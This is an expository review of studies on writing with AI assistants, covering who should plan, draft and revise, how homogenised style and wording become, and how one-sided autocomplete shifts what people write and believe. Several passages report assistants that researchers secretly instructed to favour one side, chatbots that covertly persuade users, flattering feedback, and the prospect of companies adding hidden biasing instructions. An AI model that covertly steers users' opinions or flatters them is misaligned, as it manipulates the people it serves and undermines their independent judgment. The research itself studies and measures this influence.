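Experimenters can avoid the problem of writers choosing their own requests by fixing roles in advance. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with short stories. Each story passed through six stages: a plan, a draft, a review, a revision, a second review and a second revision. Whoever worked on a stage received the previous stage's output and had to make the story as creative as possible.

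In some chains a different person did each stage, and in others GPT-4 Turbo did all of them. In the remaining four conditions, people took one role and the AI did the rest. The study used 427 stories by 333 participants, after the researchers discarded 40 that showed signs of outside material or built on stories that did.

Another 227 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7 without knowing which condition each story came from. Li and colleagues computed diversity as one minus the average semantic similarity between a story and others written from the same prompt in the same condition. All-AI stories scored higher than all-human ones for creativity (5.10 against 4.35) but much lower for diversity (0.19 against 0.53). Someone reading a single story wouldn't notice the lack of diversity, but a teacher marking 30 essays or a magazine editor would.

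The effect of adding people to an AI chain depended heavily on their role:

| The person's role | Diversity of final stories | Change since the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.358 | −0.04 |
| Writing the draft | 0.278 | −0.076 |
| Reviewing | 0.214 | Small rise, as with AI alone |
| Revising | 0.401 | +0.23 |

Stories from human plans and stories that people drafted from an AI's plan began about equally diverse, and a gap in diversity appeared as the AI revised them. An LLM's classification of the changes in the all-human and all-AI chains suggests why. It labeled 44% of the AI's changes as paraphrasing, while people removed or transformed parts of the story more often than the AI did. An AI reviser therefore tends to keep a story's events and replace its wording, so if a person contributes the events, much of that contribution survives.

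Human reviewers had almost no effect on diversity, because the AI revisers mostly didn't take their advice. The reviewers still rated their own creative contribution about as high as people in the other roles did. Human revisers had the largest effect on diversity, but they also worked last, when no AI could change the text again, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of revising from the benefit of going last. Revisers and reviewers also contributed twice per story, while planners and writers contributed once.

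Li and colleagues recommend planning as the best all-round role for a person, arguing that it raises diversity without losing the AI's creativity, whereas human revision loses some. The evidence is strong for diversity but weaker for creativity. Average creativity was 4.54 with a human reviser and 5.33 with a human reviewer, but after correction for multiple comparisons, none of the four mixed conditions differed reliably from the all-AI stories or from each other. With only about 24 chains per condition, the study could have missed a real loss of creativity from human revision, or from human planning.

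The best role also depends on how much one values diversity. When Li and colleagues combined the two scores, reviewing was best if diversity had less than about a fifth of the weight, planning if it had between a fifth and a half, and revising if it had more than half. Writing the draft was never best, although people enjoyed it more than reviewing. The exact boundaries depend on the creativity averages, which are uncertain.

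GPT-4 Turbo is old, and a newer model might follow a reviewer's advice more faithfully, which would give the reviewer more influence. Making the AI's output more random and giving each instance a different persona both increased diversity, but neither raised it to the human level. The participants and raters were not professional writers or critics. Li and colleagues recruited people for each condition separately instead of assigning them at random from one pool, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

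A bigger difference from ordinary writing is that the planners never saw the draft, so they couldn't change their goals in response to it.

### An AI that leads the writer through the steps

CoWriter, the guiding agent that Amar and colleagues built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, takes the writer through seven activities: defining the goal, brainstorming, outlining, drafting, reviewing and revising, copyediting, and a final review. The researchers adapted these activities from studies of how human teams write. The writer can skip ahead or go back.

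The agent invites the writer to contribute in a different way for each activity. During outlining, for example, it proposes possible structures and asks about the order. A second component tracks which activities are finished and which questions are still open, and reminds the main agent. For the final review, a third component sees the text and its stated goal but not the conversation, so that it reads the text more as an outside reader would.

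In the comparison with an ordinary chat and canvas, 14 students had up to 75 minutes with each system to write a blog post of 750 to 1,000 words. They were asked to base it on ten research papers and include their own opinions and experiences. The ordinary assistant consistently covered only drafting and revising. The share of sessions in which the agent addressed goal-setting was 86 percentage points higher with CoWriter, and the share was 57 points higher for outlining and 43 points higher for brainstorming. The students also took up 235 of CoWriter's questions and proposals, compared with 109 of the ordinary assistant's.

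Eleven students said they would rather publish the post they wrote with CoWriter under their own name, without further changes, and one chose the other post. The split was the same when they chose which system to use next. Nine found CoWriter less mentally demanding and three found it more demanding. Sessions with CoWriter involved more messages but were slightly shorter, at 62 minutes compared with 68, so these students took part in more of the steps without spending extra time.

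Five readers compared 30 pairs of posts and preferred the CoWriter ones most clearly for fluency and interest. The questions that most favoured CoWriter were mainly about self-expression and a human style. Three LLM judges showed a similar trend. However, three of the five human raters had taken part in the writing study, although they didn't rate pairs that included their own posts. A system that keeps asking for personal experience also has an advantage on tasks that call for it, and may help less with a technical report.

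The comparison can't show that the seven activities caused the improvement, because the ordinary assistant also had no invitations, progress tracking or outside review. Its citations pointed to passages averaging 12,754 tokens, or roughly a whole paper, while CoWriter's averaged 205. Being able to check a claim quickly may be part of why the students were more willing to sign the result.

### What to keep at each step

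Writers differ in which steps matter to them, so a division of labour that suits one may not suit another. Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, reviewed 109 papers and interviewed 15 writers. Those who cared most about content, such as academics, wanted to own the planning, while those who cared most about form, such as creative writers, wanted control over the wording and revision.

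**Planning.** Planning is the step that the evidence most supports writers doing themselves when they have a point to make. Li and colleagues found that a human plan had a lasting effect even when the AI did all the later work, and CoWriter's users valued a process that spent more time on goals and outlines. But giving the AI raw material is not the same as planning. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), people whose AI drafted from passages they had highlighted while reading accepted more of its output, edited less and felt less ownership of the text (3.7 against 4.8) than people whose AI didn't use their highlights.

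This may be because a highlight shows what interested the reader but leaves the AI to work out what to argue. The student writing about cars in the town centre would do better to give the AI her thesis and main arguments than a folder of highlighted articles. It may also matter whether she works these out before or after she first consults the AI.

**Drafting.** Whether to have AI write the first draft depends partly on the writer's skill. *Large Language Model in Creative Work* (Chen and Chan, 2024) compared using an LLM as a ghostwriter with using it as a sounding board. Experts and non-experts wrote advertisements with and without the LLM, and the study measured how often people on social media clicked on them. Using the LLM as a sounding board improved the non-experts' advertisements. Using it as a ghostwriter could make the experts' advertisements worse, because they stayed too close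 to the AI's version. The study used early models, and a better ghostwriter might do less harm, but an expert could still stick too closely to a good draft that differs from the one she would have written.

For a routine letter this hardly matters, and the writer can save a round of corrections by including the facts only she knows in the first request. However, *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which whole-paragraph suggestions could improve the text but left writers feeling it was less their own.

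**Reviewing.** Feedback has some experimental support beyond the association that Park and colleagues found. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 students in which teaching assistants could adopt or edit comments that an AI suggested. Their students produced better revisions than students whose feedback came from a human alone. The trial supports AI feedback that a teacher has checked, but it didn't compare feedback with direct edits, a comparison that would be more useful to a writer working alone with a chatbot.

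Unchecked AI feedback may help less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people improved their drafts by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5 after discussing them with an AI, though some of that gain could have come from taking a second look. Versions of the AI designed to flatter affected how much people revised but had no detectable effect on the quality of the final text. The form of the feedback may also matter. *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that writers felt more agency and ownership when the AI's comments were attached to particular passages.

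When an AI comments on a person's draft, the person decides what to do about each comment, but a person's comments on an AI's draft may have little effect if the AI makes the changes, as happened in Li and colleagues' chains. A writer who is unhappy with an AI's draft has more influence if she changes it herself.

**Final changes.** Whoever edits last can undo what came before. In the story experiment, human revision had the largest effect on diversity, though it may have lowered quality somewhat, while AI revision gradually reduced the diversity that people had added. The writer therefore has a reason to make the last pass when the text should sound like her or say something unusual. If she only wants help with spelling and grammar, she can ask for a list of corrections and enter them herself, so that the AI doesn't also paraphrase correct sentences.

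## Who supplies the ideas and opinions

A writer who works out her arguments before opening an AI tool knows which ones were hers. With inline suggestions, a finished sentence often appears when she pauses to think, before she has decided what to say. Even if she rejects it, she has read an argument she might not have thought of and had to judge it before returning to her own.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first large experiment on whether a writing assistant that favors one view changes what people write and think. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post on a mock-up of the discussion site Reddit about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that offered to continue their text about a second and a half after they stopped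 typing. For half of these people, the researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good, and for the other half, that it is bad.

Five hundred other people then judged which side each sentence took. Participants who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Those who wrote with the favourable or the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that assistant's side.

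Haste explains part of the result, since paid participants have a reason to accept whatever finishes the job. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good for society), the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds moved by 0.38 towards the assistant's side, but the posts of people who took four to six minutes still moved by 0.20. Most people also did not simply press the tab key to accept suggestions. They wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% whole from the AI.

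The participants' stated opinions moved too, though less than their writing. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, which are small effects by the usual conventions. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that the team repeated the experiment on a different topic and again found that the assistants swayed people.

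The posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence and didn't lean further as people wrote. Jakesch and colleagues point out that good arguments would be expected to win writers over gradually. This suggests that the assistant influenced where people started.

### How a suggestion becomes the writer's own point

Bhat and colleagues' study of reactive writing tried to explain this result. It analyzed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, 462 of them by people who wrote without AI. The log analysis therefore adds detail to the earlier finding but can't independently confirm it. The study also included 19 new interviews. Right after writing, each person watched a replay of their session. The interviewer paused it at moments such as when a suggestion appeared, and asked what they had been thinking.

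Many writers described being interrupted by the suggested sentences. One told Bhat and colleagues, "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Judging a suggestion also took less effort than composing a sentence, so writers began asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought about the topic.

A suggestion can pass the second question much more easily. One person had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Many statements about a subject are not wrong, but a writer working alone would choose only a few of them.

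People personalized the suggestions they accepted by changing the wording or adding an example from their lives, but they usually kept the underlying idea. Suggestions they rejected sometimes still influenced what they wrote. Two people whose assistant took the opposite side wrote counterarguments to its points, so they expressed their own opinion on a topic that came from the AI.

This helps explain the writers' feeling of control. One cited the suggestions they had turned down as evidence that the AI hadn't influenced them. But writers can refuse only the suggestions they see, and they have no say in which arguments the assistant leaves out. Two writers came to over-rely on the assistant, trusting it enough to accept suggestions without reading them to the end. Three others found the suggestions constantly intrusive, and one of these, a trained writer, typed fast to stop suggestions from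 appearing.

People writing with an assistant took about 31% of their text from its suggestions but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people writing alone. Reading the suggestions took time, and the logs show that they were on screen for about 110 of the roughly 250 seconds people spent writing.

#### What the topic counts show

Bhat and colleagues traced the ideas by having an LLM sort the suggestions and the participants' writing into 20 topics, such as "Addiction and distraction" and "Global connectivity". They then compared how often the assistant had suggested a topic with how much participants wrote about it, first in the whole text and then in only the words participants had typed themselves.

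| Link between suggestions and writing | Whole text | Self-typed text only |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in topics' shares of the text that suggestions account for | 85% | 51% |
| Additional words on a topic per suggestion seen | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing on a topic after at least one suggestion, compared with none | 3.97 times | 1.65 times |

Suppose 20% of people would write about addiction without seeing a suggestion about it. Multiplying their odds by 3.97 raises that figure to about 50%, and multiplying them by 1.65 raises it to about 29%. The text people typed themselves can include paraphrases of a suggestion and new thoughts it prompted, similar to the indirect influence that CoTrace is meant to score in chats.

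The 85% applies to averages for 20 topics under two assistants, and individual writers are far less predictable. More seriously, somebody who begins a sentence about addiction will get suggestions about addiction, so part of the association comes from the writer influencing the AI. The odds ratio of 3.97 therefore probably overstates the effect of a single suggestion.

The comparison between the two assistants is more reliable because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and keeping in touch with family. Their existing concerns can't plausibly explain this difference. Both groups also covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

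### From the text to the writer's attitude

The 2023 experiment did not establish whether the writing itself mattered, since reading the same arguments might have shifted people's opinions just as much. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested this in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. They preregistered both, fixing their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

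In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay on the use of standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone, and a second received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour the tests. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without the assistant.

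People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone, on a five-point scale where 3 meant "not sure". That average could mean that about half the people moved a whole point, or that everybody moved a little. It can't be compared directly with the 0.22 from 2023, which is in standard deviations.

The assistant also shifted people's views more than the fixed list did. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people building the one-sided views into their own writing. That is plausible, but the two groups also differed in other ways. A suggestion appears when the writer needs a sentence and fits what she has just typed, whereas a person can skim a list and forget it. The experiment shows that suggestions during writing influence people more than a list beforehand, but not which of these differences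 is responsible.

Roughly 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their attitudes also shifted. They chose to accept nothing, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, this group would have started further from the AI's position, which makes a shift towards it more notable. Such a shift would also fit the topic counts, in which suggestions were linked to what people typed themselves.

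The second experiment tracked how each person's opinions changed. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, then assigned each to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The model, GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the issue. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the AI completed the sentence with the argument that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

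Attitudes again moved towards the AI's side, while the attitudes of people writing alone did not change. The death penalty is a harder test than the subject Jakesch and colleagues used, which they chose because few people have entrenched views on it.

Few participants in any of these experiments noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. In the 2026 experiments, about three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. In 2023, only 10% of people whose opinion the assistant supported noticed the imbalance, compared with 30% of those whose opinion it opposed.

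The experiments don't establish why people's attitudes follow what they write. In an interview with Dolan, Williams-Ceci gave three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written because the mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinion from their own text, as an observer would. Or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. The third explanation applies most readily to people who accepted no suggestions, but if they still wrote a more one-sided essay in their own words, the other two would apply to them as well.

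### Why warnings may fail in co-writing

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Telling people about the bias should help if they are influenced because they don't notice it. The researchers had expected the warning to work because similar measures have had some success against misinformation.

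Warnings do reduce persuasion in chat. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with an LLM that tried to change their views on political topics. Some first read a short notice that LLMs can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in attitude by about half.

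Disclosing a chatbot's instructions can reduce its influence on people's opinions, even when labelling its content as AI-generated does not. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults. A persuasive chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice and by 13.1 points with a label saying that the content was AI-generated. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added little information. The shift fell to 6.3 points when the notice also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for.

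One possible reason for the difference is that a chatbot's argument comes from someone else, so a person who knows the chatbot's purpose has grounds to discount it. In co-writing, people end up making the argument themselves and have no obvious reason to distrust their own sentences. Mor Naaman, who worked on all three co-writing studies, told Waldron that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

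The contrast may be smaller than it looks. The co-writing experiment divided 1,097 people among four issues and several conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, with 1,216 people, found only borderline effects when analysed alone. The studies also used different warnings, topics and models.

Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside the biased suggestion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) offers some support for this from chat. It tested an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation. People who used it moved 3.3 points towards the AI's goal, compared with 15.3 for people who didn't. But the notices in the other two chat studies worked even though people read them before the conversation began, so timing alone can't explain why the warnings failed in co-writing.

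### Would an ordinary assistant have the same effect?

The researchers built all these assistants to be one-sided, which is the main reason for caution in applying the findings to everyday use. In the 2023 study, an instruction at the start of the text was not enough to keep GPT-3 one-sided, because its suggestions shifted to match a writer who argued strongly for the other side. Jakesch and colleagues had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

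If a writer has already taken a side, an assistant without such instructions may therefore be more likely to give her further reasons for her opinion than to talk her out of it. The experiments are weak evidence that ordinary autocomplete changes people's minds on the death penalty, and Bhat and colleagues caution that the persuasive effects may depend on the assistant being opinionated.

But they also argue that any assistant must choose which examples, framings and arguments to present. Suppose the student writing about cars types "Our town should close its centre to cars because" and stops to think. Her own reason might have been that her grandmother is afraid to cross the high street. The AI suggests cleaner air, which is true and relevant, so she accepts it. She now holds the same opinion for a different reason, and the tool may well suggest cleaner air to other students too. This can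 happen even if the assistant has no political bias, as long as it suggests a reason before she thinks of her own.

The evidence on interruption and choice of topic therefore applies to ordinary assistants better than the evidence on attitudes does. It also depends less on the age of the model, since a sentence suggested at the cursor is hard to ignore whether it comes from GPT-3 or a current model. The effects could be larger now if better suggestions are easier to accept, or smaller if models offer more varied points, which might narrow the writing less.

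Bias could also be deliberate, and the experiments apply more directly to that case. The company that runs a writing tool, or a client that customises it, could add a few lines of hidden instructions to make it favour a product or a policy. Naaman called explicitly built-in bias "a very plausible scenario" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

It is also unclear how long the shifts last, because the co-writing experiments measured attitudes only shortly after a single session. Persuasion by chatbot can fade quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), its effect fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 at a later follow-up. But people use writing assistants every day, and repeated suggestions might renew a shift before it fades.

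Repeated arguments from a chatbot had little effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The chatbot covertly argued against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, but moved those opinions by only about one percentage point in eight weeks. It had to wait for the topic to come up, whereas someone writing an opinion piece is already working on the topic when the suggestions arrive.

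### Writing down one's own points first

Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the seed of the idea is his. The experiments did not test this habit. Jakesch and colleagues gave no group time to make notes before the assistant appeared, and the only protective measures Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested were warnings.

There is good reason to expect notes to help, since the interviewed writers were often interrupted before they had worked out what they thought. A writer with four points on paper can return to them after an interruption. But the people in the second 2026 experiment had stated their opinions weeks earlier, and their opinions still shifted. However, they had only marked a number on a scale rather than listed their reasons, and probably few had that number in mind when they sat down to write.

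Notes are useful as a record whether or not they protect against influence. When the draft is finished, the writer can compare its main points with her notes. A point that isn't in the notes may have come from the AI or from her own thinking while she wrote, and either can be worth keeping. For each one, she can ask whether she would defend it if challenged, which is a stricter test than asking whether it is wrong. A teacher who collects a few lines of notes before students open the assistant can make the same comparison.

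A writer can also control when suggestions appear. Bhat and colleagues recommend that designers show inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is clear, move suggestions that could change her argument to a side panel, and offer several alternatives instead of one polished sentence. They based these proposals on the interviews and did not test them. A writer can do something similar with existing tools by switching off autocomplete until she has settled her main points, then asking a chatbot for arguments on both sides. The chatbot still selects the arguments, but she sees several at once and can compare them with her own list.

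## Who supplies the wording, and whose voice results

A writer can list her own points, have an AI turn them into sentences, and expect to edit the draft until it sounds like her. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues tested this approach with 81 people.

### Editing an AI draft into one's own style

Each participant chose six kinds of writing in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology, and noted the details to include. They wrote two of the six texts alone. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini turned their notes into drafts of about 150 words, and they spent at least two minutes editing each one to match their style.

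The researchers compared styles with LUAR, a model trained on texts by known authors. Unlike a measure of semantic similarity, it should give two texts by the same author a high score even if their subjects differ. When LUAR ranked 81 candidates by similarity to a participant's unassisted text, that participant's other unassisted text came first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. LUAR therefore captures a good deal of personal style but misses some.

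Editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations towards the writer's unassisted style and 0.41 away from the AI's. The drafts moved more towards their own editor's style than towards other people's, so the participants weren't just making the text sound generically human. But the edited drafts remained 1.43 standard deviations closer to AI text than to the writer's own. They were also closer to other people's edited drafts than to the writer's unassisted texts.

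The 1.43 may make the editing look less successful than it was. The unassisted texts came from different tasks, and few people write vows and an apology in the same style. The AI's style varied less from text to text, which made it easier to match.

Two drafts show how much the results varied. One participant changed about a third of an apology for shouting at a friend, switching to British spelling and admitting to "causing a bit of a scene". The edits made the text more like that person's own writing, and an AI detector that had rated the draft as almost certainly AI-written no longer flagged it. Another participant changed about 9% of a set of wedding vows, such as by replacing "quick wit" with "love". The detector's score didn't change, and the text became slightly less like the participant's own writing. Across the study, nonstandard edits, including probable typos, made texts more like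 their writers' own, so a final grammar check could remove some of what makes a text personal.

On average, participants rated their edited drafts as no less true to their style than the texts they had written alone. These ratings correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (0.24). The writers may have overlooked the AI's habits, or LUAR's scores may reflect habits that the writers don't consider part of their voice. Baumler and colleagues discuss both explanations, but their experiment can't distinguish between them. They also didn't ask the people who would receive such letters, who often know the writer's voice well.

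Afterwards, 58 of the 81 participants said they would prefer to edit an AI draft when personal style matters, while 20 preferred to write alone. Those who preferred writing alone cared more about the AI drafts' lack of originality, but the two groups didn't differ reliably in how much weight they gave to style. The participants had used invented details and would never send the letters, so they may have been easier to satisfy than someone writing a real eulogy.

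### When the AI edits a person's draft

People who write their own first draft may still lose their wording when a model revises it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their essays after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from improving the whole essay to correcting only the grammar.

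The students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays slightly and in different directions, while the models' changed it more and mostly in the same direction. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 31 to 56% fewer pronouns and 40 to 87% more adjectives, whereas the students typically changed their use of any word class by less than 5%. Essays with fewer pronouns usually included less first-person experience and argued more impersonally.

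One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the quoted phrase to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, which no longer followed.

The expert's comments may have contributed to these changes, because they covered content as well as wording and could conflict with an instruction to fix only the grammar. Larger current models may follow such a narrow instruction better. Still, the corrected sentence reads smoothly, so a writer would be more likely to catch the error by comparing it with her original than by reading the new version alone.

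### Suggesting a sentence or a paragraph

*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024) tested whether suggestion length matters. Each of the 131 participants wrote three argumentative texts: one alone, one with suggestions of up to 30 tokens (about a sentence) and one with suggestions of up to 150 tokens (about a paragraph). When participants asked for help, GPT-3 offered up to five suggestions. The table shows the average changes compared with writing alone, all statistically significant.

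| Outcome | Sentence suggestions | Paragraph suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Writer's satisfaction, from 1 to 20 | −2.14 | −1.89 |
| Felt ownership, from 1 to 20 | −3.66 | −5.65 |

Dhillon and colleagues suspect that single sentences interrupted the writers' thinking, while a paragraph gave them a structure to adapt. People who did not write regularly gained the most from paragraphs, at 0.53 points. Professional writers showed no reliable gain, but there were only about seven of them.

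Task order may explain part of the benefit of paragraph suggestions. Participants got them either first or straight after sentence suggestions, so many had already practised with the tool. The quality results also depend on GPT-3, and a current model would probably suggest better sentences.

The loss of ownership seems less tied to the old model. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a study of 176 people, short inline suggestions still reduced writers' effort but weakened their sense that the text was their own. The total amount of AI text may also matter, along with the length of each suggestion. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) credits Joshi and Vogel with the first evidence that the ratio of human to AI text affects ownership. Accepting ten separate sentences may therefore leave a writer with as little of her own wording as accepting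 two paragraphs.

### Refusing the suggested word

Most writing tools make accepting a suggestion easier than refusing it. *Nonslop* (Edwards and Togelius, 2026) reversed this with a browser game that penalises players for using words an AI suggests. As players answered prompts such as a request to describe the sky, a very small LLM predicted their next word. Using a predicted word triggered a warning in easy mode, while in hard mode the game blocked the word and the player had to find another.

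The 74 Nonslop players submitted 214 usable answers and never tried to use a suggested word in 73.8% of them. The CoAuthor writers, who faced no penalty, usually accepted suggestions. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the CoAuthor writers asked for the suggestions and most Nonslop players wrote only about nine words per answer. Still, the results fit Edwards and Togelius's view that people accept so much AI text partly because of how the tools are designed.

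Players tried to use suggested words more often when explaining something (0.79 times per answer) than in creative answers (0.12 times). Edwards and Togelius suggest people see more value in AI help when a question seems to have a correct answer. However, the game also counts suggested words that players thought of themselves, and the next word of an explanation may be easier to predict.

Seven players described in a survey what they did when the AI suggested a word they might have used anyway. Their strategies included choosing a synonym, restructuring the sentence and looking for a more emotionally specific word. So the AI can affect people's wording even when they are trying to avoid its words. Edwards and Togelius didn't compare what the players wrote with writing done without suggestions, so it is unclear whether avoiding the AI's words made the writing more individual.

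### Whether AI makes people write alike

Writers can be satisfied with a text even when its style resembles other people's. In the study by Baumler and colleagues, drafts edited by different people were 1.42 standard deviations more alike in style than the texts people wrote alone, though less alike than the unedited drafts.

Other experiments have found that AI help makes content more alike. Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a basic LLM, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that the essays varied less between authors when people used InstructGPT. The review also cites Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar. Both results fit the low diversity of the all-AI stories in Li and colleagues' experiment.

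In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 118 Indian and American participants wrote about topics chosen to bring out their cultural practices, with or without inline AI suggestions. The suggestions shifted the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. An Indian writer who wants to keep her own style may therefore have more to correct than an American writer would.

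*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a contrary result from 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI while studying a technical topic and writing an essay about it. Access to AI raised the share of text that a detector classified as AI-generated by 22 percentage points. The average similarity between essays on the same question rose by only 0.003 from 0.788, a change that was not statistically significant.

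The researchers suggest that essay questions allow many valid answers, but this explanation is hard to reconcile with the results for stories, which are at least as open-ended. A more likely reason is that all the students on a topic had the same reading material, which left their essays less room to differ in the first place. The score could also miss the convergence in style that Baumler and colleagues found, because it measures similarity of meaning.

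Essays by the people who rely on AI most can also become more alike while the average similarity across all essays barely changes. Suppose three in ten students hand in essays drafted by AI. In only about 9% of all pairs (0.3 × 0.3) are both essays AI-drafted. If similarity within those pairs rises by 0.1 and no other pair changes, the class average rises by only about 0.009, though a teacher might notice three essays that sound alike.

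How people use the AI matters too. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini. When plotted by meaning, essays by people who had it generate much of the text clustered tightly, while essays by people who used it mainly for information or advice were spread about as widely as those written without AI. The heavy users also felt that their essays were less in their own voice. People who edited drafts for Baumler and colleagues did not, possibly because they were told to edit for style. In the Abdulhai study, however, participants chose how much to use the AI, so the heavy and light users may have differed from the start.

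#### Authors who move away from AI style

In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li (2025) looked for such changes outside the laboratory. They collected more than 50,000 documents from 2021 to 2024, including both computer science papers and public messages on the chat platform Discord. They also compared what 2,100 Discord users wrote before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

To estimate how AI-like a text was, they compared how well two language models could predict it. One was a version of GPT-2 trained only on text from before 2022, and the other was the newer Llama 3. A text counted as more AI-like if Llama found it easy to predict and GPT-2 found it hard. The Discord users fell into three main groups:

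- 18% wrote in a more AI-like style than before.
- 21% kept or moved further from their earlier distance to AI style.
- 41% changed their style moderately but wrote more about AI.

The remaining fifth fitted none of these groups. By mid-2023, the average score had risen 23% on Discord and 15% in the papers. It later fell to 18% below its peak on Discord and 12% below its peak in the papers. Doshi and Li interpret the fall as people avoiding a style that had become embarrassing.

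The researchers didn't observe who used AI or ask anyone about their motives, so this evidence is indirect. Somebody's style can become more AI-like because they read a lot of AI text, and some people's style will drift the other way by chance. Expressions that appeared after 2022 could also be easier for Llama than for GPT-2, although the researchers adjusted for topic.

These results are still compatible with the experiments, because the experiments measure what happens to texts written with AI, while the Discord data include people who may never write with it. If some people adopt AI phrasing and others avoid it, the adopters will sound more alike and differ more from everyone else.

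The balance could shift if more people let AI handle the wording. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), researchers had a single LLM rewrite every abstract in a set of research papers. The rewriting weakened traces of the authors' native languages more than those traces had weakened between the years before LLMs and the years after. The researchers call the result an upper bound on the effect of current practice, because many authors don't use LLMs to write and others use them only for parts of a text.

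### Assistants adapted to the writer's style

An ordinary request doesn't by itself make an AI write in the user's voice, even when it includes samples of their writing. Baumler and colleagues checked whether o4-mini had picked up a participant's style from their notes and found no sign that it had.

In *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (Hwang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), 19 professional writers each wrote one passage of about 200 words with ordinary GPT-4 suggestions and another with suggestions based on a 200-word sample of their own work. The writers learned which was which only after finishing both.

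Most writers preferred the personalised assistant, saying that it needed less correction and helped them express themselves naturally. But they asked both assistants for suggestions about equally often and accepted them at similar rates. Thirty keen readers then compared passages that six of the writers had produced with the assistants against a text the same writer had written alone. For preserving the writer's voice, they gave passages written with the personalised assistant 3.30 out of 5 and those written with the ordinary one 3.37, which is not a reliable difference. When they didn't know which text was which, they rated the solo texts as more likely to be purely human.

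This is weak evidence against personalisation in general. The readers knew each writer only from one short text, and GPT-4 had only 200 words to imitate. Current models can take in far more of a writer's work and may imitate their style better.

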